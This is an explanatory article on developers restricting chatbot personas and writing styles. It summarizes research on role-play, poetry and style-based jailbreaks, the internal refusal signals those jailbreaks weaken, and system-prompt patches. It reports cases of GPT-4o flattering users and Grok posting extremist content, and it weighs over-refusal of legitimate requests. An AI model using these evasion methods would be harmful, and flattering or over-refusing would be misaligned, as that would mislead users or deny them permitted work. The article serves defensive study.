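# Restricting writing styles and personas in deployed chatbots as a safety measure, and what it costs users

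## What developers restrict, and why

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can write in almost any style a user names and can play a character for a whole conversation. People use this for fiction, games, teaching and making dull text readable. Some also use it to get content the chatbot would refuse if asked plainly. In response, developers have forbidden certain roles and styles, trained their models to refuse them, or removed the features that offer them. These measures also affect users who weren't seeking such content.

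Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a monologue by a poisoner who is proud of his work and sounds expert. The chatbot can make the speech menacing and vain without including anything that would help a reader poison someone. A second user may send a request in mostly the same words but want the speech to contain working instructions that the developer prohibits. That user can also claim to be writing a novel, and some real novelists want more technical detail than a developer will allow, so a stated purpose does little to show whether a request is acceptable. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a model has only the current exchange to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation, the intent behind the request or how the answer will be used.

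### How a chatbot gets its voice

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chatbot, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, including sermons, court judgments, forum arguments and many novels with villains. To predict a sermon well, the model has to reproduce how sermons sound. After pretraining, it can therefore write in many voices but doesn't consistently use any one of them.

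OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, explains that a language model can continue any text, but that OpenAI then trained its models on conversations in which they play a single participant, "the assistant". This later training gives a model a default tone and habits, and at this stage the developer also teaches it to refuse certain requests.

The last piece is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave in a particular product. With different system prompts, the same model can act as a clerk for a bank and a wizard for a games studio. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a "system prompt update" in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

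A chatbot's usual voice is one of many that the model can produce. In a style request, the user asks the chatbot to write in a given manner, such as a genre, a register or a named author's voice. A persona is a character or personality that the chatbot speaks as, whether the user or the developer chose it. The two overlap (a request to explain a tax return in a pirate's voice is arguably both), but a persona tends to last longer, and the user can talk to it.

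Most restrictions on a voice make the model decline to write in it but leave the ability intact. To remove the ability, a developer would have to keep the relevant material out of pretraining, or train the model afterwards in a way that erases what it learned. For a style, this is probably hard to do without harming other abilities, since the text that lets a model write a menacing speech also lets it summarize or criticize one. Because the ability remains, the developer can easily lift the restriction, and a user who finds a request that doesn't trigger the refusal can use the ability in full.

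### Jailbreaks and false refusals

A jailbreak is a user's message or conversation that obtains content the developer meant the model to refuse. Researchers measure a model's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts in a test that succeed. The rate depends heavily on which attempts the testers chose and how they judged success, so rates from different tests are rarely comparable. It also depends on whether they counted each attempt or each user who kept trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

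A false refusal, which some researchers call over-refusal, is a refusal of a request that the developer's own rules allow. The false refusal rate is the number of these refusals divided by the number of allowed requests in the test. Anyone judging a restriction needs both this rate and the attack success rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

The proportion of ordinary users matters too. In a hypothetical case, one in a thousand requests for a villain's monologue is a disguised attempt to get prohibited instructions, and a filter stops 90% of those attempts while wrongly refusing 2% of the other requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter stops 90 attempts and refuses 1,998 legitimate requests. The same arithmetic applies to any rare misuse of a common request, and it is the main reason a restriction with a small error rate can still annoy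 a lot of people.

### Where a restriction can sit

The system prompt is the easiest place to restrict a persona or style. A developer can add a sentence that forbids it, and the restriction can take effect the same day. This kind of prompt-level patch corrects the model's behaviour without retraining it. It is also hard to see from outside. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of the messages that set up a product, and it commits to being open about significant changes it makes this way to its own consumer products.

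Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so they apply in every product that uses it, including products whose developers wrote no restriction. They take longer to change than a written rule and are less exact. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec, and two of them are relevant to roles and styles. Training can't cover every situation that real users produce, and a model that gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons may behave differently in a new situation.

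Developers can use a classifier, a separate model that labels messages or answers as allowed or prohibited, to block an answer, warn the user or alert staff. The classifier does not write the answer, so it is not asked to play a character such as a villain. Automated monitoring can also catch a problem with a model as a whole. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags for a version of its o4-mini model, and the company withdrew that version less than a week after deploying it.

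The fourth place developers can apply restrictions is the product. They decide whether to offer a menu of personalities, whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, how long a conversation may run and which models a user can choose. ChatGPT's settings let users pick a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. Removing one of these features doesn't change the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to developers through its API, which lets outside software call a model. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure in its notes, but a retirement for safety would work the same way.

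### Three reasons for restricting a voice

Developers restrict roles and styles for largely unrelated reasons, and a single rule can serve more than one of them.

In the poisoner's case, the developer restricts the voice to stop evasion. It objects to the instructions, not to villains, but the voice has turned out to be a way to get the instructions. If the developer could reliably block them in every voice, this case would give it no reason to restrict any voice.

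In restrictions that protect authors and real people, by contrast, the voice itself is the problem. An imitation of a living novelist may compete with her books even if no sentence in it is dangerous, and a chatbot that speaks as a named politician may mislead people about what he thinks. Users encountered one such restriction in 2026, when chatbots refused to write in the style of named authors. Developers also consider their own legal and reputational risk. One of OpenAI's three goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from these harms.

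The remaining reason is to protect users, especially minors. A role-play can harm the person taking part even if every line would be harmless in print. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec on users' ties to the wider world. It discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, including when the user sees it as a companion. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which require the model to refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with them.

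When a developer restricts a style for one reason, the case is good evidence of how fast such a restriction can be applied, whether it holds and how often it misfires, but poor evidence of whether it would serve another purpose. Suppose a line in a system prompt stops nine in ten requests for a living author's style, and most of the people asking wanted a pastiche and gave up when they didn't get one. People seeking prohibited instructions have more reason to keep trying, so a similar restriction may not stop them at the same rate.

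### OpenAI's rules on roles, fiction and harmful content

OpenAI published a full text of its Model Spec in October 2025, added the rules for teenagers that December, and made smaller changes on 18 August 2026. A larger reorganization followed on 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the list of absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 framework therefore still governs what a user may ask a model to be.

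Under that framework, users can largely choose the model's roles and styles. OpenAI divides its rules into hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. Tone and style are the weakest defaults, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's own example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The model should also generally roast a user who asks for it, despite another default against abuse. The rule for point of view is stricter. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), under the October revision users and developers can explicitly ask for a given perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it supposes they would like to hear. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance in that revision, arguing that the right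 style varies with the user's language, culture and preferences.

Harmful content comes under the hard rules. OpenAI rules out any help with biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism and child abuse, among other things. Since September 2025, the company has preferred "safe completion" to flat refusal when a request runs into such a limit. The model helps with as much of the request as it safely can and is open about what it won't do.

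A role-play request is a user instruction, so it can override a default but not a hard rule. Putting an instruction in a villain's dialogue gives it no extra authority. A poisoner may boast, swear and threaten, but he may not recite a working method of poisoning if the developer prohibits it. Under the October 2025 text, the model should also not let lower-ranked material, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranked principles. In principle, then, the model gains no extra licence from having played a character for forty turns.

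This distinguishes the novelist from the second user by the content of the speech, which seems right, but it doesn't settle how much chemistry a convincing poisoner may know. OpenAI relies on worked examples for such judgements, and one of them supports the novelist. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first presses the user to justify the venture ethically. By the same reasoning, a writer should not have to prove that the novel exists. A monologue with slightly too much detail is a more difficult case, and Thezvi complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

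The Spec also lets outside developers be stricter. OpenAI gives them broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to lose them to competitors. A storytelling app could ban villains altogether without breaking the rules.

The models do not reliably behave as the Spec describes. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and in October 2026 it said publicly that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. To track this gap, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of test scenarios in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The set covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, so a model could score well overall and still handle one kind of request, such as role-play, poorly.

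Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a different type of document, which it calls a constitution. CNA described OpenAI's October revision as following Anthropic's approach, since both companies now set out the values behind their models' behaviour. Thezvi thinks the two documents are further apart than before, because OpenAI's consists of rules of action while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue, and because in October OpenAI removed or cut back passages that told its model to be kind, to be curious and to love humanity. Thezvi has the better case on substance, because OpenAI's document is still a set of rules even though it opens with a list of values.

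The difference could matter particularly for personas. A rule against giving out a poison's recipe applies, as written, to whichever character the model is playing. If the restraint is instead part of the model's own character, it is less clear whether it holds when a user asks the model to play someone else, such as a villain. Much then depends on whether the model keeps its own judgement about what to disclose, as an actor would. Both companies still have to train the restraint into the model, and training may tie it to the default voice more closely than either company intends.

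## Why a role or a style can weaken a refusal

Researchers can partly test whether training ties a model's restraint to its default voice. Several groups have used open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change, to find out what differs inside a model when it refuses a harmful request asked plainly but answers the same request in another voice.

### How a model arrives at a refusal

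A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list over a few dozen layers of calculation, drawing on earlier tokens. The chat software inserts a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark the start of the answer. Models usually refuse with a stock opening such as an apology, so whether a model refuses depends heavily on the hidden states at these formatting tokens.

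To refuse a harmful request, a model first has to represent the request as harmful in its hidden states. That information then has to affect the hidden states at the start of the answer, and those states have to lead the model to write a refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the state at the last formatting token. At the last token of the request, the states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then made the wrong decision. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model refused. When the researchers deleted the formatting tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell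 by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

The grouping is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the states directly, a method called activation steering. They subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and added the difference, a "harmfulness direction", to the states of a new request. They built a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request.

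To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. For harmless requests, where the correct answer is no, adding the harmfulness direction made the model start to answer yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left its answer unchanged. A model can therefore refuse a request that it would still label harmless.

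This separation helps explain false refusals as well as jailbreaks. When Llama 2 wrongly refused harmless requests, its internal states at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some types of jailbreak weakened the refusal signal, and in some of those cases the harm signal stayed high. They also found that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal.

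A role or style could keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, for example when a fictional setting makes the request seem harmless. The developer then has to improve the model's recognition of harm. Better recognition won't help much if the model already recognizes the harm but the role or style keeps this from affecting its answer.

### What role-play changes inside the model

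In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) sent harmful requests from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first plainly and then inside four role-play templates they had written. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. Inside the templates, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average. Qwen3-14B refused 99.4% of the plain requests in one set and none of them under any template.

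A difference in system prompts may explain part of this fall, but it can't explain most of it. For three of the models, the plain version included a generic one-line system prompt that the role-play version lacked. Gemma-2-9B gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't accept system prompts, and its refusals fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on one set and from 41.0% to 5.9% on the other. In a separate experiment that kept the system prompt setting constant, average refusals across three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

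To see where the refusal was lost, they wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form. They then averaged the hidden states over each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Call this difference *r* for plain requests and *δ* for the same requests in role-play. Their score for how much of the original difference survives is

(*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*),

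where the dot is the ordinary product of two lists of numbers, multiplied entry by entry and summed. A score near 1 means that the difference is about as strong in role-play as in the plain version, and a score near 0 means that little of it is left along the original direction.

For three of the models, Chowdhury and colleagues could compare requests that the model kept refusing in role-play with requests that it stopped refusing. Where it stopped, the late-layer scores on one test set fell from 0.75–0.80 at the request to 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. Where it kept refusing, the scores at the start of the answer were 0.26–0.30. They call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", and it suggests that role-play mostly acts after the model has detected the harm.

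The scores are still only correlated with refusal, and the requests that a model kept refusing may differ in other ways, such as by being more blatant. The architecture also explains some of the gap between the two positions, because these models process text from left to right. Instructions that follow a request can change the states at the start of the answer, but not the states at the request itself. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may encode it in a form that the score doesn't detect.

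### What the causal tests establish

The researchers then edited the states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. With the best settings, adding the missing part of the difference back into role-play requests restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. When they instead removed the difference from plain requests, the models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused.

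These are best-case figures, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. The repair was also inconsistent, raising refusals in Qwen3-14B by 99.2 percentage points under one template and by 0.2 points under another.

A stricter test used fixed settings and a reserved set of 258 requests, although 230 of these had already appeared in earlier stages. The researchers shifted each model's internal states towards what they would have been without the scenario, the part of the template that sets the scene. With no persona in the prompt, this reduced harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they achieved a 56.2-point reduction by replacing the outputs of just three attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

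The prompt was the same with and without the edits, so the edits show that the state just before the answer influences whether these models refuse. They don't show that role-play works by weakening a signal on its way from the request to the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the later components through which the influential ones acted, but the results were no different from those for control components. The "relay" in their title is a proposed link that fits the measurements, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism.

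The edits also increased false refusals. Cancelling the effect of the scenario raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. This is consistent with the edit mainly pushing the model towards refusing, as the refusal direction did for Zhao and colleagues, without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How much the persona contributes

A role-play prompt usually contains more than a character. Chowdhury and colleagues split their templates into three parts: the persona and its assignment, the scenario around the request, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination of these parts without changing the request. The table gives averages over three models, both test sets and all four templates. The rates in a row don't add up to 100% because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

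| Parts added to the request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

A persona raised the rate of harmful help by less than four percentage points on its own, but by about 31 when a scenario was already present. The highest rate without a persona was 65.8%, so most of the full template's effect didn't depend on having one.

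The exact effect sizes are less certain than they appear in the table. Another model judged the answers and marked about 16% of them as uncertain across the experiment. If all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable direction, the persona's contribution to the full template could disappear or reverse. Even then, adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still raise the rate of harmful help.

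Earlier work gave more reason to suspect the persona itself. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in chatgpt*, assigned ChatGPT various personas through its system prompt and measured toxicity in more than half a million of its outputs. Toxicity rose by up to six times, depending on the persona. Even an ordinary public figure could increase toxicity. The output became significantly more toxic when the persona was the boxer Muhammad Ali.

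That result describes ChatGPT in 2023, and toxicity isn't the same as a failed refusal. In the 2026 experiment, which measured harmful help, a persona had little effect without an accompanying scenario or instructions. The two findings are compatible, since a persona may change the opinions a model expresses much more easily than the instructions it will give users. Deshpande and colleagues also found that ChatGPT targeted some groups about three times as much as others regardless of its persona, which suggested a fault in the underlying model as well as in particular characters.

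### When training links a style to compliance

Styles can weaken refusals even when nobody chose them for that purpose. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) noticed in *When Style Breaks Safety* that many requests in standard safety tests include an ordinary formatting instruction, such as asking for a list. They removed the style wording from 2,134 of these requests and kept the harmful core. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the style wording than without it.

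One proposed explanation is superficial style alignment. Developers teach a model to be helpful by training it on thousands of harmless requests with good answers. If many of these requests ask for a list, the model may learn to fulfil requests for lists without checking what the lists are for. It is then more likely to fulfil a harmful request written in the same style.

Two observations by Xiao and colleagues fit this explanation. Models that gave more attention to the style wording, relative to the harmful part, tended to show a larger rise in attack success (a rank correlation of 0.456). For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the style wording in requests with a raised success rate overlapped more with that data. Both patterns could have other causes. For example, common phrasing may be easier for a model to follow.

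Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They further trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests and answers. The underlying requests were the same for every copy, but were worded as requests for lists for some copies, as requests for poems for others, and in a mixture of styles for others. All the copies became easier to jailbreak, which is a known effect of further training even on harmless data. Copies trained on a single style became much easier still to jailbreak when the harmful requests came in that style. Mixing in more examples with no style wording largely removed this added vulnerability, and training on diverse styles did the least damage overall.

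Since the researchers controlled the training data, this shows that training on a style can cause the weakness, but not how much of the weakness in a commercial model comes from such training. The copies trained on lists became more vulnerable in other styles too.

In a larger test with 10,000 examples per style, the rise in attack success varied widely. Training Llama 3.1 8B on legal documents raised attack success on requests for legal documents by about 57 percentage points, while training Gemma 3 12B on news stories raised it by less than 2 points on requests for news stories. Adding a few safety examples in the matching style, a defence called SafeStyle, prevented the rise in both cases, which also supports the paper's explanation.

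Xiao and colleagues didn't measure whether their models still detected harm in the requests. In an earlier, related test, Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests and found that the harm signal barely changed, although the models' behaviour did. Training on a style may work similarly, mainly changing what the model does with a request, but nobody has shown this for the style experiment.

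### A model can identify a poem and still answer it

Poetry is a harder case than a list because it changes the wording of a request as well as its format. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,200 harmful prose requests and their poetic versions on Qwen3-14B. The attacks succeeded 10.44% of the time in prose and 46.92% of the time in poetry.

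Researchers tested whether the model failed because it didn't recognize the poems as poems. They recorded how much attention it gave to different kinds of words in the request as it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, and condensed this into 72 numbers. A simple statistical classifier could use these numbers to tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it could predict whether the answer would be safe with only about 66% accuracy for poems and 67% for prose. The model's attention therefore clearly reflected the form of a request but was a poor guide to whether the model would refuse.

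"Recognize" is meant in a limited sense here. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests, and the classifier relied most on attention to punctuation and small grammatical words. It may have detected these differences even if the model has nothing like a concept of poetry. The measurements also cover only attention, and the rest of the model's computation may contain a clearer signal about safety. They are still evidence against the simple explanation that the model processes a poem as ordinary prose and misreads it.

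The researchers also removed individual poetic devices from poems and added them to prose, in a small trial of 30 request pairs. No single device accounted for the effect. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but it also changed the requests' vocabulary, to which Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the result. The gap between 10% and 47% therefore can't be attributed to poetic form alone. Some of it probably comes from requests in which the harm was less explicit. Failing to recognize harm is a different problem from the one Chowdhury and colleagues observed in role-play.

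### Would banning a voice help?

Refusals may fail in a role or style because they generalize poorly beyond the plain requests the model trained on. If so, banning one role or style doesn't fix the weakness, and users can trigger the same failure with another. A ban could still prevent a lot of harm if a few roles or styles cause most of the failures.

The role-play table allows a rough estimate of what a ban would achieve. If a developer banned personas perfectly, and people seeking harmful content kept the rest of the template, harmful help would fall from 80.2% to 65.8%. If the developer also banned invented scenarios, it would fall to 26.4%. But that broader ban would cover most fiction and many training exercises, so it could no longer usefully be called a restriction on voice.

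Poetry looks like a better candidate for a ban, since a perfect ban would return the attack success rate on Qwen3-14B to the prose rate of about 10%, provided users went back to prose. But according to Sorokoletova and colleagues, earlier research had slightly more success with folktales than with poems, so a ban on poems would leave at least one equally serious way to attack the model.

The style experiments are the strongest evidence against bans. Xiao and colleagues found that lists, news stories, legal documents and computer code can all weaken a refusal, and no developer could ban these because they are much of what people use chatbots for. The researchers also found that the risky styles depend partly on the training data, so a list of banned styles that suited one model might be wrong for the next, and could go out of date whenever the developer retrained the model.

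The evidence suggests that poor generalization is the main fault. The failures occur across unrelated voices and most of the models tested, and researchers could create a new failure by changing only the style of harmless training examples. But almost all of the internal measurements come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and large commercial models may generalize better.

None of these studies measured which voices people use to get prohibited content from a deployed chatbot. If most of these people copy one popular character and give up when it stops working, banning that character would help even though the fault remained. A developer could check this by comparing attack success before and after a ban, as long as its testers were free to switch to another voice when the first failed.

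## Instructions in the system prompt

The quickest way to ban a character or a style is to write the ban into the system prompt. Developers have corrected chatbots with written instructions since at least 2023, when Microsoft gave Bing Chat a list of rules. They still do so when a model produces unwanted output in public and they can't wait for a new model.

### How a prompt-level patch works

Each time a user sends a message, the model processes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message as one long text, with formatting tokens to mark the source of each part. If the developer has added a sentence that forbids speaking as a real politician, that sentence affects the hidden states at the start of the answer, as any other words in the text can, and makes some answers more likely and others less. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. If the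 developer deletes the sentence, it no longer affects new conversations.

Models learn from training examples to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, as Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. Nothing in the software forces the model to obey the added sentence, so this priority can fail by accident or because a user works against it.

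Developers accept this because retraining a model is slow. They have to find the cause of the problem, prepare new data, run the training and test the result. To patch the system prompt, someone writes a sentence and checks that it helps. The extra text makes each message slightly more expensive, but the developer can apply it to a single product and withdraw it within minutes if it causes trouble.

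### How goblins got into GPT-5.5

In 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt instruction to curb a harmless habit in its models, which had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the habit's origin. According to this account, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its release in November 2025. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation led to Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select.

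The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, its responses mentioned the word nearly 80 times as often as other responses. The instruction in its system prompt to use playful language explained part of the difference, and training explained the rest. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a high score, and one of the scores rewarded answers that suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on this measure than other answers to the same problem.

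OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature mentions increased during training with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Some of the rewarded playful answers contained creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training. It found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5.

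OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company then added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt, OpenAI's name for this kind of system prompt.

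Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the instruction's wording, which was public because OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line version. The instruction, which appears twice in the prompt, tells Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI has not said how much the instruction reduced these mentions.

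### What the patch left in place

The patch let OpenAI respond before it could train the habit out of the model, but it applied only to Codex. Gizmodo described what appeared to be a Google employee's chat logs with agents that ran on GPT-5.5 through other software, and at least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day. Presumably those agents didn't have Codex's instruction. A developer who corrects a model only in the prompt has to repeat the correction in every product that uses the model, and can't control the prompts that outside companies write.

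Users could also remove the instruction. For people who liked the goblins, OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines about them from Codex's instructions and starts the program with the rest. If those lines had contained a safety restriction, the command would have removed that too. ChatGPT users can't edit the system prompt this way because it stays on OpenAI's servers, but they can still write messages that conflict with it.

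The instruction was also broader than the problem it addressed. It banned other animals and creatures, which includes frogs, although OpenAI had found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate. The exception for relevant animals leaves the model to decide which ones a user needs. This hardly matters for a coding tool. A similar restriction on villains would leave the model with a much harder decision, and its mistakes would affect novelists.

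System prompts have had the same partial effect on Claude. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data. In a repeat of the search, the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude made the failures much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did "not solve these issues". Those prompts describe the intended behaviour at length, so a single added sentence would probably do less.

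### Flattery in GPT-4o and offensive posts from Grok

OpenAI had less time to act in April 2025 than it had with the goblins, which did no harm while it looked for their cause. An update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April, made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said in its published explanation that it changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, then began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about a day. It attributed the behaviour to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

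OpenAI used the patch here as a stopgap until it could replace the model. It could replace the model within days only because it still had a version without the fault. GPT-5.5 had the fault from the start, so going back to an earlier model would have meant giving up all its other improvements.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's public system prompt instructing it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July, but in an apology on 12 July it blamed a different set of instructions, which an update had made active for 16 hours. Those instructions were to reflect the tone and context of the posts Grok answered and not to worry about offending people. xAI said that they, not the underlying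 model, had led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. A few days later, xAI changed the prompt again because Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own.

xAI's explanation is its own, and outsiders can't fully check it. If it is right, a few sentences about tone were enough to bring out content that the company didn't want, and deleting them was a proper repair, since nothing needed correcting in the weights. The speed that makes a patch attractive also let xAI put the harmful instructions in front of the public with too little testing.

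### When the user asks for the opposite

Nobody using Codex had asked for goblins, so the instruction only had to overcome the model's own tendency. A ban on a persona, by contrast, matters only when a user requests that persona, which puts the user's message in conflict with the system prompt. The useful figure is therefore how often the model follows the system prompt when the two conflict.

Chatbots usually obey a single ban when no other instruction conflicts with it. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o obeyed an instruction to avoid certain keywords 95% of the time and a ban on commas every time, when each was given alone.

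Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested what models do when the user's message conflicts with the system prompt. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 cases. They tested six models and used a program to check which rule each answer satisfied.

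Given one rule at a time, the models obeyed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When another rule conflicted with the one in the system prompt, they obeyed only the system prompt's rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average, depending on the model. Larger models didn't always do better. GPT-4o averaged 40.8%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 45.8%. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt that it must always follow the rule raised its rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer, more detailed ones.

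The remaining cases include answers that followed neither rule, so the user's rule didn't prevail in all of them. Geng and colleagues used arbitrary formatting rules, which a model may treat as less important than a ban on harmful content. Still, the gap between the two conditions is so large that a developer shouldn't assume a patch that works with cooperative users will also work against someone who wants the banned style or persona.

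Telling the model which source should take priority doesn't help much either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. Models may not keep track of the sources well enough to apply the ranking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by the label that marks its source.

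These failures further reduce what a ban on personas could achieve. In the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, a perfect ban would cut harmful help from 80.2% to 65.8%. A written ban that removed the persona only half the time would cut it to about 73%, if nothing else changed.

Geng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and later ones do better. On an internal OpenAI test of conflicts between system and user instructions, GPT-5-Mini followed the system prompt 84% of the time without extra training to do so. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

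### Long conversations

People who want a persona often want it for a long conversation, but models tend to follow instructions less closely as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to.

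Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well models keep following instructions over 50 turns. They took rules about style, format and length from real conversations, gave them to a model at the start of simulated chats, and had another model check every answer. With one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns across 11 models, and by at most 12% for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With three rules, average accuracy fell by 38% when all three were given at the start and by 63% when they were added one at a time.

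These rules came from the user's messages, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how long a model follows a system prompt. A model might follow a system prompt for longer, since developers train it to give that text priority. But nobody in these conversations tried to make the model break a rule. Mu and colleagues put rules in the system prompt, followed by up to 20 examples of unrelated role-play or translation. Their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B broke the rules more often as the number of examples grew, but only when the examples were separate turns of a conversation rather than part of one long message.

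Other results are more encouraging. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept all 12 tracked facts correct through at least 140 turns of a noisy conversation. But many of those facts came up repeatedly, and a model can state a rule correctly in a summary and still break it while answering something else. *Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that models drift within limits instead of getting steadily worse. If so, a developer could measure where obedience levels off and decide whether that level is acceptable. The averages from *SEQUOR* fall over 50 turns, which doesn't rule out their levelling off in longer conversations.

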